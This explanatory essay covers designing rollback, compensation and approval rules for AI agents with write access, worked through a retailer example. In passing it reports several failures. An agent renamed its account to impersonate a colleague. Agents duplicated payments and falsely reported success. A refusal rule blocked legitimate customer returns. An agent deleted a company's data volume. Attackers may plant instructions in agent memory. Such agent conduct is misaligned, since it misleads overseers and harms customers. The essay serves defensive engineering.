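Soft deletion requires every program that reads the data to respect the deletion mark. A mailing program that ignores it will write to customers who have closed their accounts. Soft deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting, and an agent whose credentials permit immediate erasure can bypass the waiting period before data is erased. That period has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake. In the reports of file misuse where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% later. A day would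 probably have been enough for most of them, but a customer whose account disappears may not try to log in for months.

### Two hundred wrong addresses

Suppose the retailer takes a snapshot at 09:55, and at 10:00 the assistant wrongly edits 200 addresses. By 10:30, when somebody notices, staff have corrected 15 other records. Restoring the snapshot repairs all 200 addresses but erases the staff's 15 corrections and every order and payment recorded since 09:55. Customers will still have paid for orders that the retailer no longer has on record.

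Selective undo reverses only the assistant's edits. For each of the 200 log entries, the software compares the address now in the database with the one the assistant wrote. If they match, it restores the before-image. If they differ, someone has edited the record since, and the software leaves it for an employee. If 6 of the 200 customers had already replaced the wrong address themselves, the software would leave those 6 records unchanged for an employee to review.

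| Method | The assistant's 200 edits | The 6 customers' own edits | The staff's 15 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 09:55 snapshot | All gone | Lost | Lost |
| Write back all 200 before-images without checking | All gone | Lost | Kept |
| Check each record, then write back | 194 reversed, 6 left for an employee | Kept | Kept |

Comparing values can still miss an edit. An employee may have phoned a customer, confirmed that the address the assistant entered was right, and saved the record again without changing it. A version number that increases with every save would reveal this. The software should also compare and write within one transaction, or someone could edit the address between the two steps.

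If the retailer has a snapshot but no before-images, it can restore the snapshot on a separate machine and copy only the 200 addresses from there. It would then lose any address changes those customers made between 09:55 and 10:00.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tests this conflict on 300 tasks in which a valid change followed an unwanted change to an agent's own harness. Restoring the full state lost the valid change. The selective methods could preserve it, but they did worse when both changes affected the same structure. For the retailer, the hard case would arise if an employee merged two customer accounts after the assistant had altered the address on one of them. The software would then have no single field to restore, and someone would have to work out what the merged account should contain.

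### Decisions based on the wrong data

Between 10:00 and 10:30, other programs were reading the wrong addresses. The warehouse software may have copied 30 of them onto shipping labels, and the assistant may have refused a refund because a customer's address didn't match the one on file. Selective undo corrects the 200 addresses but not the labels or the refusal. To find those, the retailer needs a log of reads as well as writes, so it can see which programs read the bad records in those 30 minutes.

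Ding and colleagues define rollback to include the decisions and side effects that a bad record caused. Some agent memory systems they survey can save and restore earlier states but don't link a bad memory to the decisions the agent based on it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording what each agent task reads and writes. When the system cancels a task, it undoes that task's writes and any tasks that read them, while unrelated tasks continue. In the retailer's case, this would undo the labels and the refused refund but keep the staff's 15 corrections.

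The proposal leaves open how much of a long task to undo at once, and when an agent should repair partial effects instead. One task may also edit files, add database rows and call a web service, and according to the paper nobody has studied how to coordinate rollback across all of these. Reversing every decision made after someone read an affected record can undo too much, since an employee may have opened the account only to find a phone number and not relied on the address. Giving staff a list of possibly affected decisions to review seems safer than reversing them automatically. Parcels that have already left the warehouse need other remedies, because restoring the records does not bring them back.

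### YoloFS: staging and snapshots for files

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues designed for coding agents, sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS leaves the original untouched, stores the new contents separately, and shows the agent the files as if the change had been made. The agent can't commit its changes itself. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes.

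By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of the changes. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot, which Zhong and colleagues call "travel", and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so that the user can inspect them later and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake. Developers use the version-control program Git for similar purposes, but Git tracks only selected files and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

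A snapshot cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, who can allow or deny that one access or turn the answer into a lasting rule. The user can therefore refine the permissions during the run, without predicting everything the agent will need. YoloFS names the file when it asks, so a user who would have approved a harmless-looking build command can see that it is trying to read a login key.

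Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects, such as a formatting script that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight, although its instructions didn't mention destructive changes. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal. One of these tasks involved a deployment script that copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original.

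The unwanted changes in those three tasks stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them. But the experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have done so. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code long, and a missing file is much easier to spot in a project that small than in a summary of thousands of changes.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, while OpenAI's Codex, running without YoloFS, succeeded in all of them. YoloFS also reduced the responses required from the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Staging evidently didn't hinder simple work, though each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file. In a longer test on the Linux source code, committing more than 100,000 staged files added 3.5 seconds.

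YoloFS covers only files. It can't stage or reverse a change an agent makes to a remote database, an email it sends, or a request to a cloud company, such as the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. It also can't help once a user has allowed the agent to read a secret. Agents working in parallel get separate staged views of the same folder, but another system has to reconcile their changes. For the retailer, YoloFS would protect the program code behind the customer-service assistant but not the customer database.

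### STRATUS: undoing failed repairs

Reversing a change to a cloud service can mean restoring which programs are running and their settings, as well as files. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs faults in such services. The agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read. A mitigation agent attempts repairs, an undo agent reverses the ones that fail, and only one of these two can write at a time.

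STRATUS records the state of a service before repairing it. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, and for each change STRATUS saves the earlier state of the affected part on a stack. Afterwards, STRATUS calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is higher than before, the undo agent restores the saved states, newest first. Otherwise, the changes stay. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the changes, which brings it back to 15. STRATUS rejects commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

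Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level once a repair has either succeeded or been undone. They assume that the undo agent restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent is writing, and they acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice. The guarantee also covers only harm that the severity score measures. Two hundred wrong addresses would set off no alert, so a system with this rule would keep them. The guarantee doesn't apply during the repair, so customers may have no service while severity stands at 30.

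Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 6 for the best competing agent. A version that attempted only one repair per problem solved 2, and a version that retried without undoing its failed repairs solved 3. Retrying therefore helped very little unless the agents could undo failed repairs, although 13 problems is a small sample. The complete system took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. It solved eight ITBench problems by restarting programs, which happened to clear the artificial faults, but Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on persistent faults in real systems.

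Refusing every action that lacks an undo can also block useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The software blocked a change unless it could first work out an acceptable way to reverse it. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business but fell for 5 of the 6 models in retail. The scores measure task completion, not harm prevented, so they cannot establish whether the blocked actions were worth blocking.

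### Restoring what the agent knows

After a rollback, an agent's context (the conversation, commands and results that the model receives as input) may describe changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the context together with the files. It saves both as a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It takes the earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again.

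Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. A checking program told the agent the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended if the agent failed the same one five times in a row. They also removed parts of the system in turn. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
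| Context restored, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files restored, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note about the failure | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding, presumably because the agent then worked from a false description of its files. Rewinding without a note was also worse. In the experiment, the model always chose its most likely output, so an agent returned to the same files and context was liable to repeat its mistake.

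In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files, six of them deliberately malformed, without altering those six. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. After rewinding, it had the original files and its finished repairs. The note recorded the harmful setting, so the agent chose another and completed the task. An agent that started from scratch after each failure also got the files back, but lost the repairs every time and had still not finished after 26 restarts.

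The gain from 62.2% to 87.8% probably overstates what most users would see. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, completion rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also relied on the checking program to reveal failures, and the retailer's assistant would have no comparable check for a wrong address. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it doesn't undo requests to outside services.

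A note can mislead the agent if it mixes lessons with facts that the rollback has made false. After the retailer restores its database, "the bulk-edit tool ignores the postcode field" is still useful, but "the customer's address is now 12 Mill Lane" is wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, the history of earlier attempts and the reason for the last failure. The method leaves out the agent's current state, which the agent takes from the restored checkpoint instead. The agent must also verify again any observation that depended on an undone action. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with.

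Many agents also have a memory that persists between sessions. If the retailer's assistant has stored the wrong address there, it may enter that address again next week, after staff have corrected the database. Rewinding the session may not remove the address from memory. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoMem* that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't restore data stored for a user or an entire application. Their system saves a version of the whole memory at every write. When a user asks in ordinary language to undo something, the system finds the matching version, and from then on the agent can read only what that version contains.

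Keeping old versions of the agent's memory uses more storage than keeping only the latest one. It also has the same drawback as the 09:55 snapshot, because returning to an old version discards everything valid that the agent has stored since. If only one address is wrong, the retailer would do better to correct that entry. Restoring the whole memory makes more sense when nobody knows how much of it is wrong, for example after an attacker has planted instructions in it.

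### What makes a rollback claim credible

A supplier's claim that its agent's changes are fully reversible is hard to believe if the agent's credentials can also delete the backups, as happened at PocketOS. Like the audit log, backups belong in a separate account whose credentials the assistant can't reach. If the assistant's own account has to send backups there, it should be able to add them but not delete them or shorten how long the retailer keeps them. A live copy of the database on a second machine is no substitute for a backup, because it normally copies any deletion within seconds.

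Staff also have to rehearse restoring from the backup, because a backup job can run without errors for months while leaving out a table that someone added later. In a rehearsal, they restore the backup to a separate machine, compare a sample of records with the log, start the retailer's software on the restored data and time the process. They should also rehearse selective undo, including some test records that someone has edited after the agent did. Published results can't replace these rehearsals. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions came mainly from code repositories and test environments. Kang and colleagues likewise describe the reversal steps their software works out in advance as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery will succeed.

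Finally, the retailer should know how much recent data it could lose. Engineers call the maximum acceptable loss, measured as a length of time, the recovery point objective. Suppose the retailer takes a snapshot every hour and needs 20 minutes to copy it to the separate account. If an agent destroys the database and its local snapshots at 10:19, the 10:00 snapshot has not finished copying. The retailer has to restore the 09:00 snapshot and loses 79 minutes of orders, which is about the most it could lose on this schedule. The retailer must also keep its backups for longer than a mistake might go unnoticed. If it deletes them after seven days and discovers the wrong addresses on the ninth, every remaining backup will contain them.

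## What can be done about effects that have left the system?

Snapshots and before-images reverse only changes to data the retailer controls. Suppose the retailer's assistant pays a £30 refund by mistake, and an employee restores the database to its state an hour earlier. The database no longer lists the refund, but the customer still has the money, because the bank keeps its own records. The assistant may then find no refund on the order and pay it again. Restoring the database also leaves emails in the customer's mailbox and orders in the supplier's system, because the retailer doesn't control those either.

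Restoring an agent to an earlier state also leaves its outside effects in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have reversed the name change or withdrawn the message. They estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 other failed runs. This figure doesn't show how often outside effects prevented recovery, because in 56 of those runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

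### Sagas

The usual remedy is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that can't be erased. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, built a method around such actions, although their aim was to make databases faster. A long transaction holds records that shorter ones need, so they proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, with other work able to run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend what the saga has done so far.

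*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each step, T₁ to Tₙ, with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁. The failed step needs no compensation, because each step is supposed to take effect completely or not at all.

However, other people can see a half-finished saga and act on it. Databases can avoid this with two-phase commit, in which every participant first guarantees that it can complete its part, and then all of them commit together. Chang and Geng reject two-phase commit for agents because it takes more coordination and can leave them blocked. It also requires every participant to support that guarantee, which email doesn't.

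### A refund, an order and an email

A customer's £80 coffee machine arrives broken, and she agrees to a £50 model instead. The assistant refunds the £30 difference, orders the cheaper machine from a supplier, and emails her that it will arrive on Thursday. An hour later the supplier reports that the model is out of stock. All three steps have succeeded, so a saga compensates for each of them, starting with the email.

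| Step | Compensating action | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Email the delivery date | Send a correction | Some goodwill | She has read the first email and may have arranged to be at home |
| 2. Order the £50 machine | Cancel the order | A cancellation fee, if the supplier charges one | The supplier's record of the order |
| 1. Refund £30 | Charge her £30 again, if she agrees | Payment fees and perhaps an employee's time | Both payments on her statement |

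The assistant should cancel the order even though the supplier can't fill it, because otherwise a machine may arrive when stock returns. Undoing the steps in reverse is useful here too, because if the assistant took the £30 first, the customer would see an unexplained charge while still expecting the coffee machine promised in her latest email.

But if all three compensations succeed, the customer is back where she started, having paid £80 for a broken machine. She would presumably rather have the other £50 back. The retailer should therefore correct the email, cancel the order, and pay a further refund instead of reversing the first one. A mechanical saga can't do this unless someone has specified which steps are still worth keeping.

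A compensation can also fail. If the supplier's cancellation service is down, the harness can try again later. If the customer's card has expired or she refuses the charge, retrying won't help, and an employee has to take over with a list of which steps the software has compensated and which it hasn't. The other compensations, such as correcting the wrong delivery date, should usually go ahead in the meantime.

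### Who writes the compensations?

In SagaLLM, a language model plans the task, and the system sets the compensating actions when it assembles the workflow. Chang and Geng illustrate this with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, which takes five bookings: a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a return flight. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, pays any cancellation fees, and replans the affected part of the trip. This approach can handle tasks that no developer foresaw, but it depends on the model choosing the right cancellation and supplying the right booking number. In one of their tests, a delayed flight disrupted a family's Thanksgiving dinner plan, and compensation only meant rewriting a schedule, with no bookings to cancel or fees to pay.

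*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles reversal outside the model. A developer declares that "cancel flight" compensates "book flight", and that the cancellation needs the confirmation reference from the booking. The tool's maker can also put the pair in the tool's description, so that it is available to any agent that uses the tool. RAC records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the compensating actions. It then adds a summary of these steps to the agent's context, so that the agent can take into account that the flight is no longer booked.

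Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM. All four used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash unless stated otherwise. On simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, their success rates were 90%, 91%, 98% and 100% respectively. Handing the customer to a person without leaving side effects also counted as success. On the telecoms tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% and RAC in 99%, but SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks itself, compared with 99% for RAC.

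They also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times.

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but the breakdowns are permanent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

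The flight task is the closest to a saga, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs of this task. With the stronger model, however, the plain agent solved all three runs of the task with permanent breakdowns. Three runs per task are too few to draw firm conclusions from either result.

The comparison also can't settle whether a person or a language model should write the compensations. In most runs RAC used a language model to find the pairs, as SagaLLM does. On the two machine tasks the researchers also declared the pairs by hand, and RAC succeeded in every run with either method. They tested a version of SagaLLM that they had repaired themselves, because the published code failed when they ran it. The experiments do support keeping a log of what the agent has done and compensating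 from that log. SagaLLM replans after an unexpected event, and in one extra run without limits it went through ten rounds of planning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, which would be expensive for a retailer whose suppliers charge for cancellations.

RAC has three weaknesses that matter for the coffee machine. First, it compensates for everything in the log, so it would try to take back the £30. Perera and colleagues leave partial compensation to future work. Second, RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues defend this rule with a print command, which has no "unprint" and which RAC would otherwise have to treat as an error. But the rule also treats an email tool without an "unsend" as harmless. Third, in their published procedure, the first compensation that fails ends the rollback and returns an error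 to the user. If a supplier's cancellation service were broken, RAC wouldn't try to undo the earlier steps.

### Working out the recovery before acting

POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues, has the opposite default and blocks a change unless it finds a way to reverse it. A person first catalogues the tools, recording for each one whether another tool exactly reverses its change, whether the change is reversible under some condition, whether another tool partly compensates for it, or whether it uses something up or reaches an outside party. Before a tool call runs, POLAR searches the catalogue for a series of recovery steps and scores each step between 0 and 1. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

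The score for a compensating step is the catalogue writer's confidence in it multiplied by one minus the expected loss. Suppose the retailer assigns cancelling a supplier order a confidence of 0.95 and an expected loss of 0.10 for the fee. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the order can go ahead. An email to a customer scores 0 because it reaches an outside party, and any plan that includes one also scores 0.

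This may explain part of POLAR's poor performance on the retail tasks, where the calls it blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Customers can legitimately ask for these. Kang and colleagues didn't label the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so they don't know how many refusals were mistaken. POLAR can also wrongly approve a call if the catalogue omits an outside effect.

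One of the paper's own experiments raises a more basic doubt about whether deriving a recovery path works better than refusing almost every change. It tested a small model on the airline tasks with a version of POLAR that recognised only exact reversals. None of the airline's tools exactly reverses another, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the average task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue, a difference well within the margin of error. The recovery path may still help an employee check, before the payment goes out, how the retailer would get the money back.

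### Doing the same thing twice

Compensation depends on knowing what the agent has already done, and an agent restored to an earlier point may have no memory of it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The software restores it to a point before the transfer, so it sends the money again. The bank would reject a repeated reference number, but the agent generates a new one, so the bank treats the transfers as separate payments. In their experiment with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs made a duplicate transfer, while none of 10 runs without a restore did. Their survey of 12 tools and frameworks for building or running agents found none that ensured an outside action would happen exactly once.

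Restoring an agent can also give it back a single-use approval it has already used. Zheng and colleagues found that a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused it. Ding and colleagues warn that a restore can also bring back a permission that someone has since revoked.

An ordinary programming error can cause duplicates, even without a crash or restore. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs of agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps. A program may add a product to a basket, create an address, and then fail while placing the order. The agent sees the error and rewrites the program, although the first two actions have already taken effect. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the recovery did harm in 30. After weighting the sample, they estimated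 the rate at 24.6%, with an uncertainty range of 15.6% to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an earlier action. The other ten deleted something or made a new mistake, such as emptying a basket the user had filled or ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 had been corrected by the end of the run. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, and few of the models were recent, so the rate may be quite different with other apps or newer models. The mix of harms is more informative than the rate, because it means preventing duplicates removes only part of the damage.

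Reading the record back, as the harness does after an address edit, prevents some duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests what agents do when a write times out. When they could immediately check whether the write had worked, the leading models duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in transit, the check found nothing and the same models duplicated the write in 56%. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that a write takes effect exactly once unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. The agents' own reports are no protection, because they reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

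### Identifiers, records and outboxes

The standard defence is the stable request identifier from the audit log. In Li's experiments, offering an identifier for every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. But in Trofimov and Novikov's trial with one open-weight model, harm didn't measurably decrease when the model had to supply the identifiers itself, and the model gave the same operation a new identifier after rewriting its program. The two results are compatible, since repeating a request after a timeout is simpler than recognising the same operation in a program the model has just rewritten, and the trial covered only 17 episodes.

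Letting the model decide whether to retry is risky. In *RetryBench* (2026), moving "retry" to the top of a list of options made two OpenAI models choose it less often when the service's guarantees were unclear. The harness should therefore set the rules for retrying as well as assign the identifier.

Computing the identifier from the request's content can block legitimate writes. For example, a retailer that used the order number and amount would block a second legitimate £10 refund on the same order. Trofimov and Novikov checked this method against the 30 harmful recoveries and found that it would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of them. It would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 episodes, such as when an agent had emptied a basket and needed to add the same product again.

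An identifier prevents a second payment only if the payment service stores it with the result, returns that result when the request is repeated, and keeps both for as long as the retailer might retry. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol that requires an identifier in its ordinary web interface but leaves it optional in the version meant for agents' tools. A request without one can follow the agent version's rules and still lead to a second payment and a second order. The retailer therefore has to check what each service guarantees for the interface its assistant uses.

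For services that make no such promise, the retailer can keep its own record of released effects. Zheng and colleagues propose putting this record between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a language model compares the recipient and amount in each new request with the record, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the requests mean the same thing, the software returns the old result without contacting the service. If they differ, it blocks the new request until somebody confirms that the agent is deliberately taking a different course of action. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this yet, and the model could make mistakes in the comparison.

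Such a record requires less from the outside service, but it can't supply information the retailer never received. If the connection dropped before the bank replied, the record shows only that the assistant attempted a refund. The retailer then needs another way to find out from the bank whether the refund went through, such as a search by order number or a daily statement.

An outbox avoids some of these problems by postponing the action. The assistant writes "refund £30" and "email the customer" into a table in the retailer's own database, and a separate program carries them out once the task has passed its checks. If the assistant fails before then, the retailer can delete the waiting entries and has no outside effects to compensate for. Trofimov and Novikov suggest holding a program's writes like this until the whole program has succeeded, although they didn't test it. The sending program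 still needs request identifiers, because it may crash after making a payment but before marking the entry as sent.

An outbox can't hold an action whose result the next step needs. While the order for the coffee machine sits in the outbox, the assistant can't find out that the machine is out of stock. The supplier needs to offer a stock check or, better, a reservation that expires if nobody confirms it. With either, the retailer can hold the refund and the email until it knows that the machine is available.

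### When no compensation exists

Zhai and colleagues suggest adding compensating commands to tools that lack them, but the retailer can't add one to a customer's mailbox. For such actions, the retailer has to limit the damage beforehand. The mildest measure is a delay. If the assistant's emails wait two hours in the outbox, the supplier's message arrives in time for the email about Thursday to be cancelled. Railway, an outside service, provides a similar delay by waiting 48 hours before deleting a volume. A delay is useless if nobody reviews the waiting actions and no new information can arrive, and it is unsuitable for a message the customer needs at once.

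Limits suit actions whose harm grows with their size or number. A cap of £50 per refund still allows the assistant to pay out £5,000 in a hundred refunds, so the retailer also needs a cap on the number. Allowing at most 40 refunds a day would limit the daily loss to £2,000. The payment service or the harness has to enforce both caps and count across all sessions, since a restored agent may have no record of the refunds it has already paid. Limits are much less help with private data, because even one email containing another customer's order history is a disclosure.

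For emails like that, the assistant can write a draft and leave an employee to send it. The retailer loses much of the time it hoped to save, and the check works only if the employee reads the draft, but the assistant can still do the searching and writing. This makes most sense where there are few messages or the possible harm is serious.

Some actions don't justify giving the assistant any power to carry them out. If the retailer erases deleted accounts at once and keeps no copy, it can have the assistant pass deletion requests to staff instead. As the PocketOS deletion showed, this requires removing both the "delete account" tool and the deletion permission on every credential the assistant can reach.

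## When should the system act, and when should it ask first?

A confirmation prompt is a compromise between withholding a tool and letting the assistant use it freely. But every prompt takes somebody's time and attention, so the retailer has to decide which actions are worth one.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

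Horvitz chose among these options by expected utility. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and an option's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The values in this table are invented, and g is the probability that the user wants an appointment.

| Option | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if the user doesn't | Expected utility |
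|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8g |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8g |

With these values, doing nothing is best when g is below 0.25, acting is best when it is above 0.75, and asking is best in between. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to a user who is concentrating on something else, and if that lowers the window's value from 0.2 to 0, the upper threshold rises to 0.8. Users could also set LookOut's two thresholds themselves. Horvitz points out that doing so implicitly assigns values to the outcomes.

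LookOut sometimes did less instead of asking. If it couldn't tell which day a meeting was on, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, if the retailer's assistant isn't sure that a customer wants her account deleted, it could mark the account for closure in 30 days.

LookOut's worst mistake was usually opening an unwanted window. An assistant with write access can make mistakes that cost pennies or thousands of pounds, so the retailer needs a rule that accounts for the size of the damage.

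### When asking pays

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if the mistake stands, r the chance that somebody reverses it in time, and k the cost of reversing it. The average damage from a wrong action is then

D = (1 − r)L + rk.

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is pD. Now let c be the cost of asking and q the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake. If the assistant asks, the retailer always pays c, and the mistakes that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − q)D on average. Asking therefore pays when c + p(1 − q)D is less than pD, which simplifies to

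pqD > c.

The following figures are illustrative.

| | Address edit | Bulk account deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss if the mistake stands (L) | £50 | £20,000 |
| Chance of reversal in time (r) | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cost of reversal (k) | £2 | Not applicable |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of asking (c) | £0.50 | £0.50 |
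| Damage from a wrong action (D) | £4.40 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss without asking (pD) | £0.09 | £400 |
| Expected loss that asking prevents (pqD) | £0.04 | £200 |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

The assistant should edit the address without asking, because asking would cost 50p and prevent only 4p of expected loss. It should ask before the bulk deletion, because asking would also cost 50p but prevent £200 of expected loss.

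However, it may be optimistic to assume that a reviewer catches half of all mistakes. An experiment described in the next section suggests a catch rate of 0.136. At that rate, asking before a bulk deletion prevents only about £54 of expected loss. That is still more than asking costs, but about £346 of expected loss remains on every bulk deletion, so a prompt alone is a poor safeguard.

Making the deletion reversible reduces the expected loss much more. Suppose the retailer switches to soft deletion, and staff reverse 95% of wrong deletions in time at a cost of £100 each. A wrong deletion then costs £1,095 on average, and the expected loss falls to about £22, even without a prompt. If the retailer can't make the deletion reversible, it should compare the remaining expected loss of £346 with what it gains by letting the assistant do the job. An employee who could do the job reliably in an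 hour would cost far less than £346, so the retailer should withhold the permission.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. If they reject a fraction f of correct actions, and each rejection costs B in delay and repeated work, asking is worthwhile only when pqD exceeds c + (1 − p)fB. With f = 0.02 and B = £20, the extra term adds about £0.39 to the cost of a £0.50 prompt.

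It also assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch an expensive mistake as a cheap one. Reviewers may mostly notice obvious mistakes, which a customer would have reported within minutes anyway. Catching one of those saves the £2 cost of reversal, not the average damage of £4.40, so asking is worth less than pqD.

Because the rule compares averages, a 2% chance of losing £20,000 counts the same as a certain loss of £400. A small retailer that could not survive the larger loss should give it more weight. The inputs are also guesses, but asking about the deletion prevents an expected loss 400 times the cost of asking, so large errors in the estimates would not change the decision. Errors could matter more for a £30 refund, where the two figures might be much closer.

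Finally, the rule assumes that the burden of a prompt and its chance of catching a mistake don't depend on how many other prompts the reviewer answers. But reviewers who answer hundreds of prompts are unlikely to stay equally attentive.

### How a read-only assistant chooses

If a customer with two open orders asks when her parcel will arrive, a read-only assistant can ask which order she means or give both dates. Giving both is often better, because reading an extra date takes her only a few seconds. An assistant with write access can't cover both possibilities this way. If she asks for a refund without saying which order, refunding both would be a mistake.

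A clarifying question establishes what the customer wants, while a confirmation prompt checks what the assistant is about to do. An assistant with write access may need to ask both, because it can understand a request perfectly and still select the wrong account.

### Three common rules

Few organisations will estimate six quantities for every tool call, so designers tend to use simpler rules. One is to **ask before every irreversible action**. This works for the bulk deletion, but an irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose the assistant sends 300 routine dispatch emails a day, of which 2% contain a mistake, and each mistake costs the retailer £1 in goodwill. Asking before each email would cost £150 a day and, if reviewers caught half the mistakes, prevent £3 of loss.

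The rule can also miss expensive reversible actions. An employee can correct a wrong price on the website in seconds, but customers may order hundreds of items before anyone notices. Even when the software allows a reversal, r depends on whether somebody acts in time.

Singapore's government framework for agents lists three reasons to require approval besides irreversibility: high stakes, unusual behaviour, and limits set by users. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the framework in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. These three reasons would cover the wrong price, at least if somebody had classified price changes as high-stakes.

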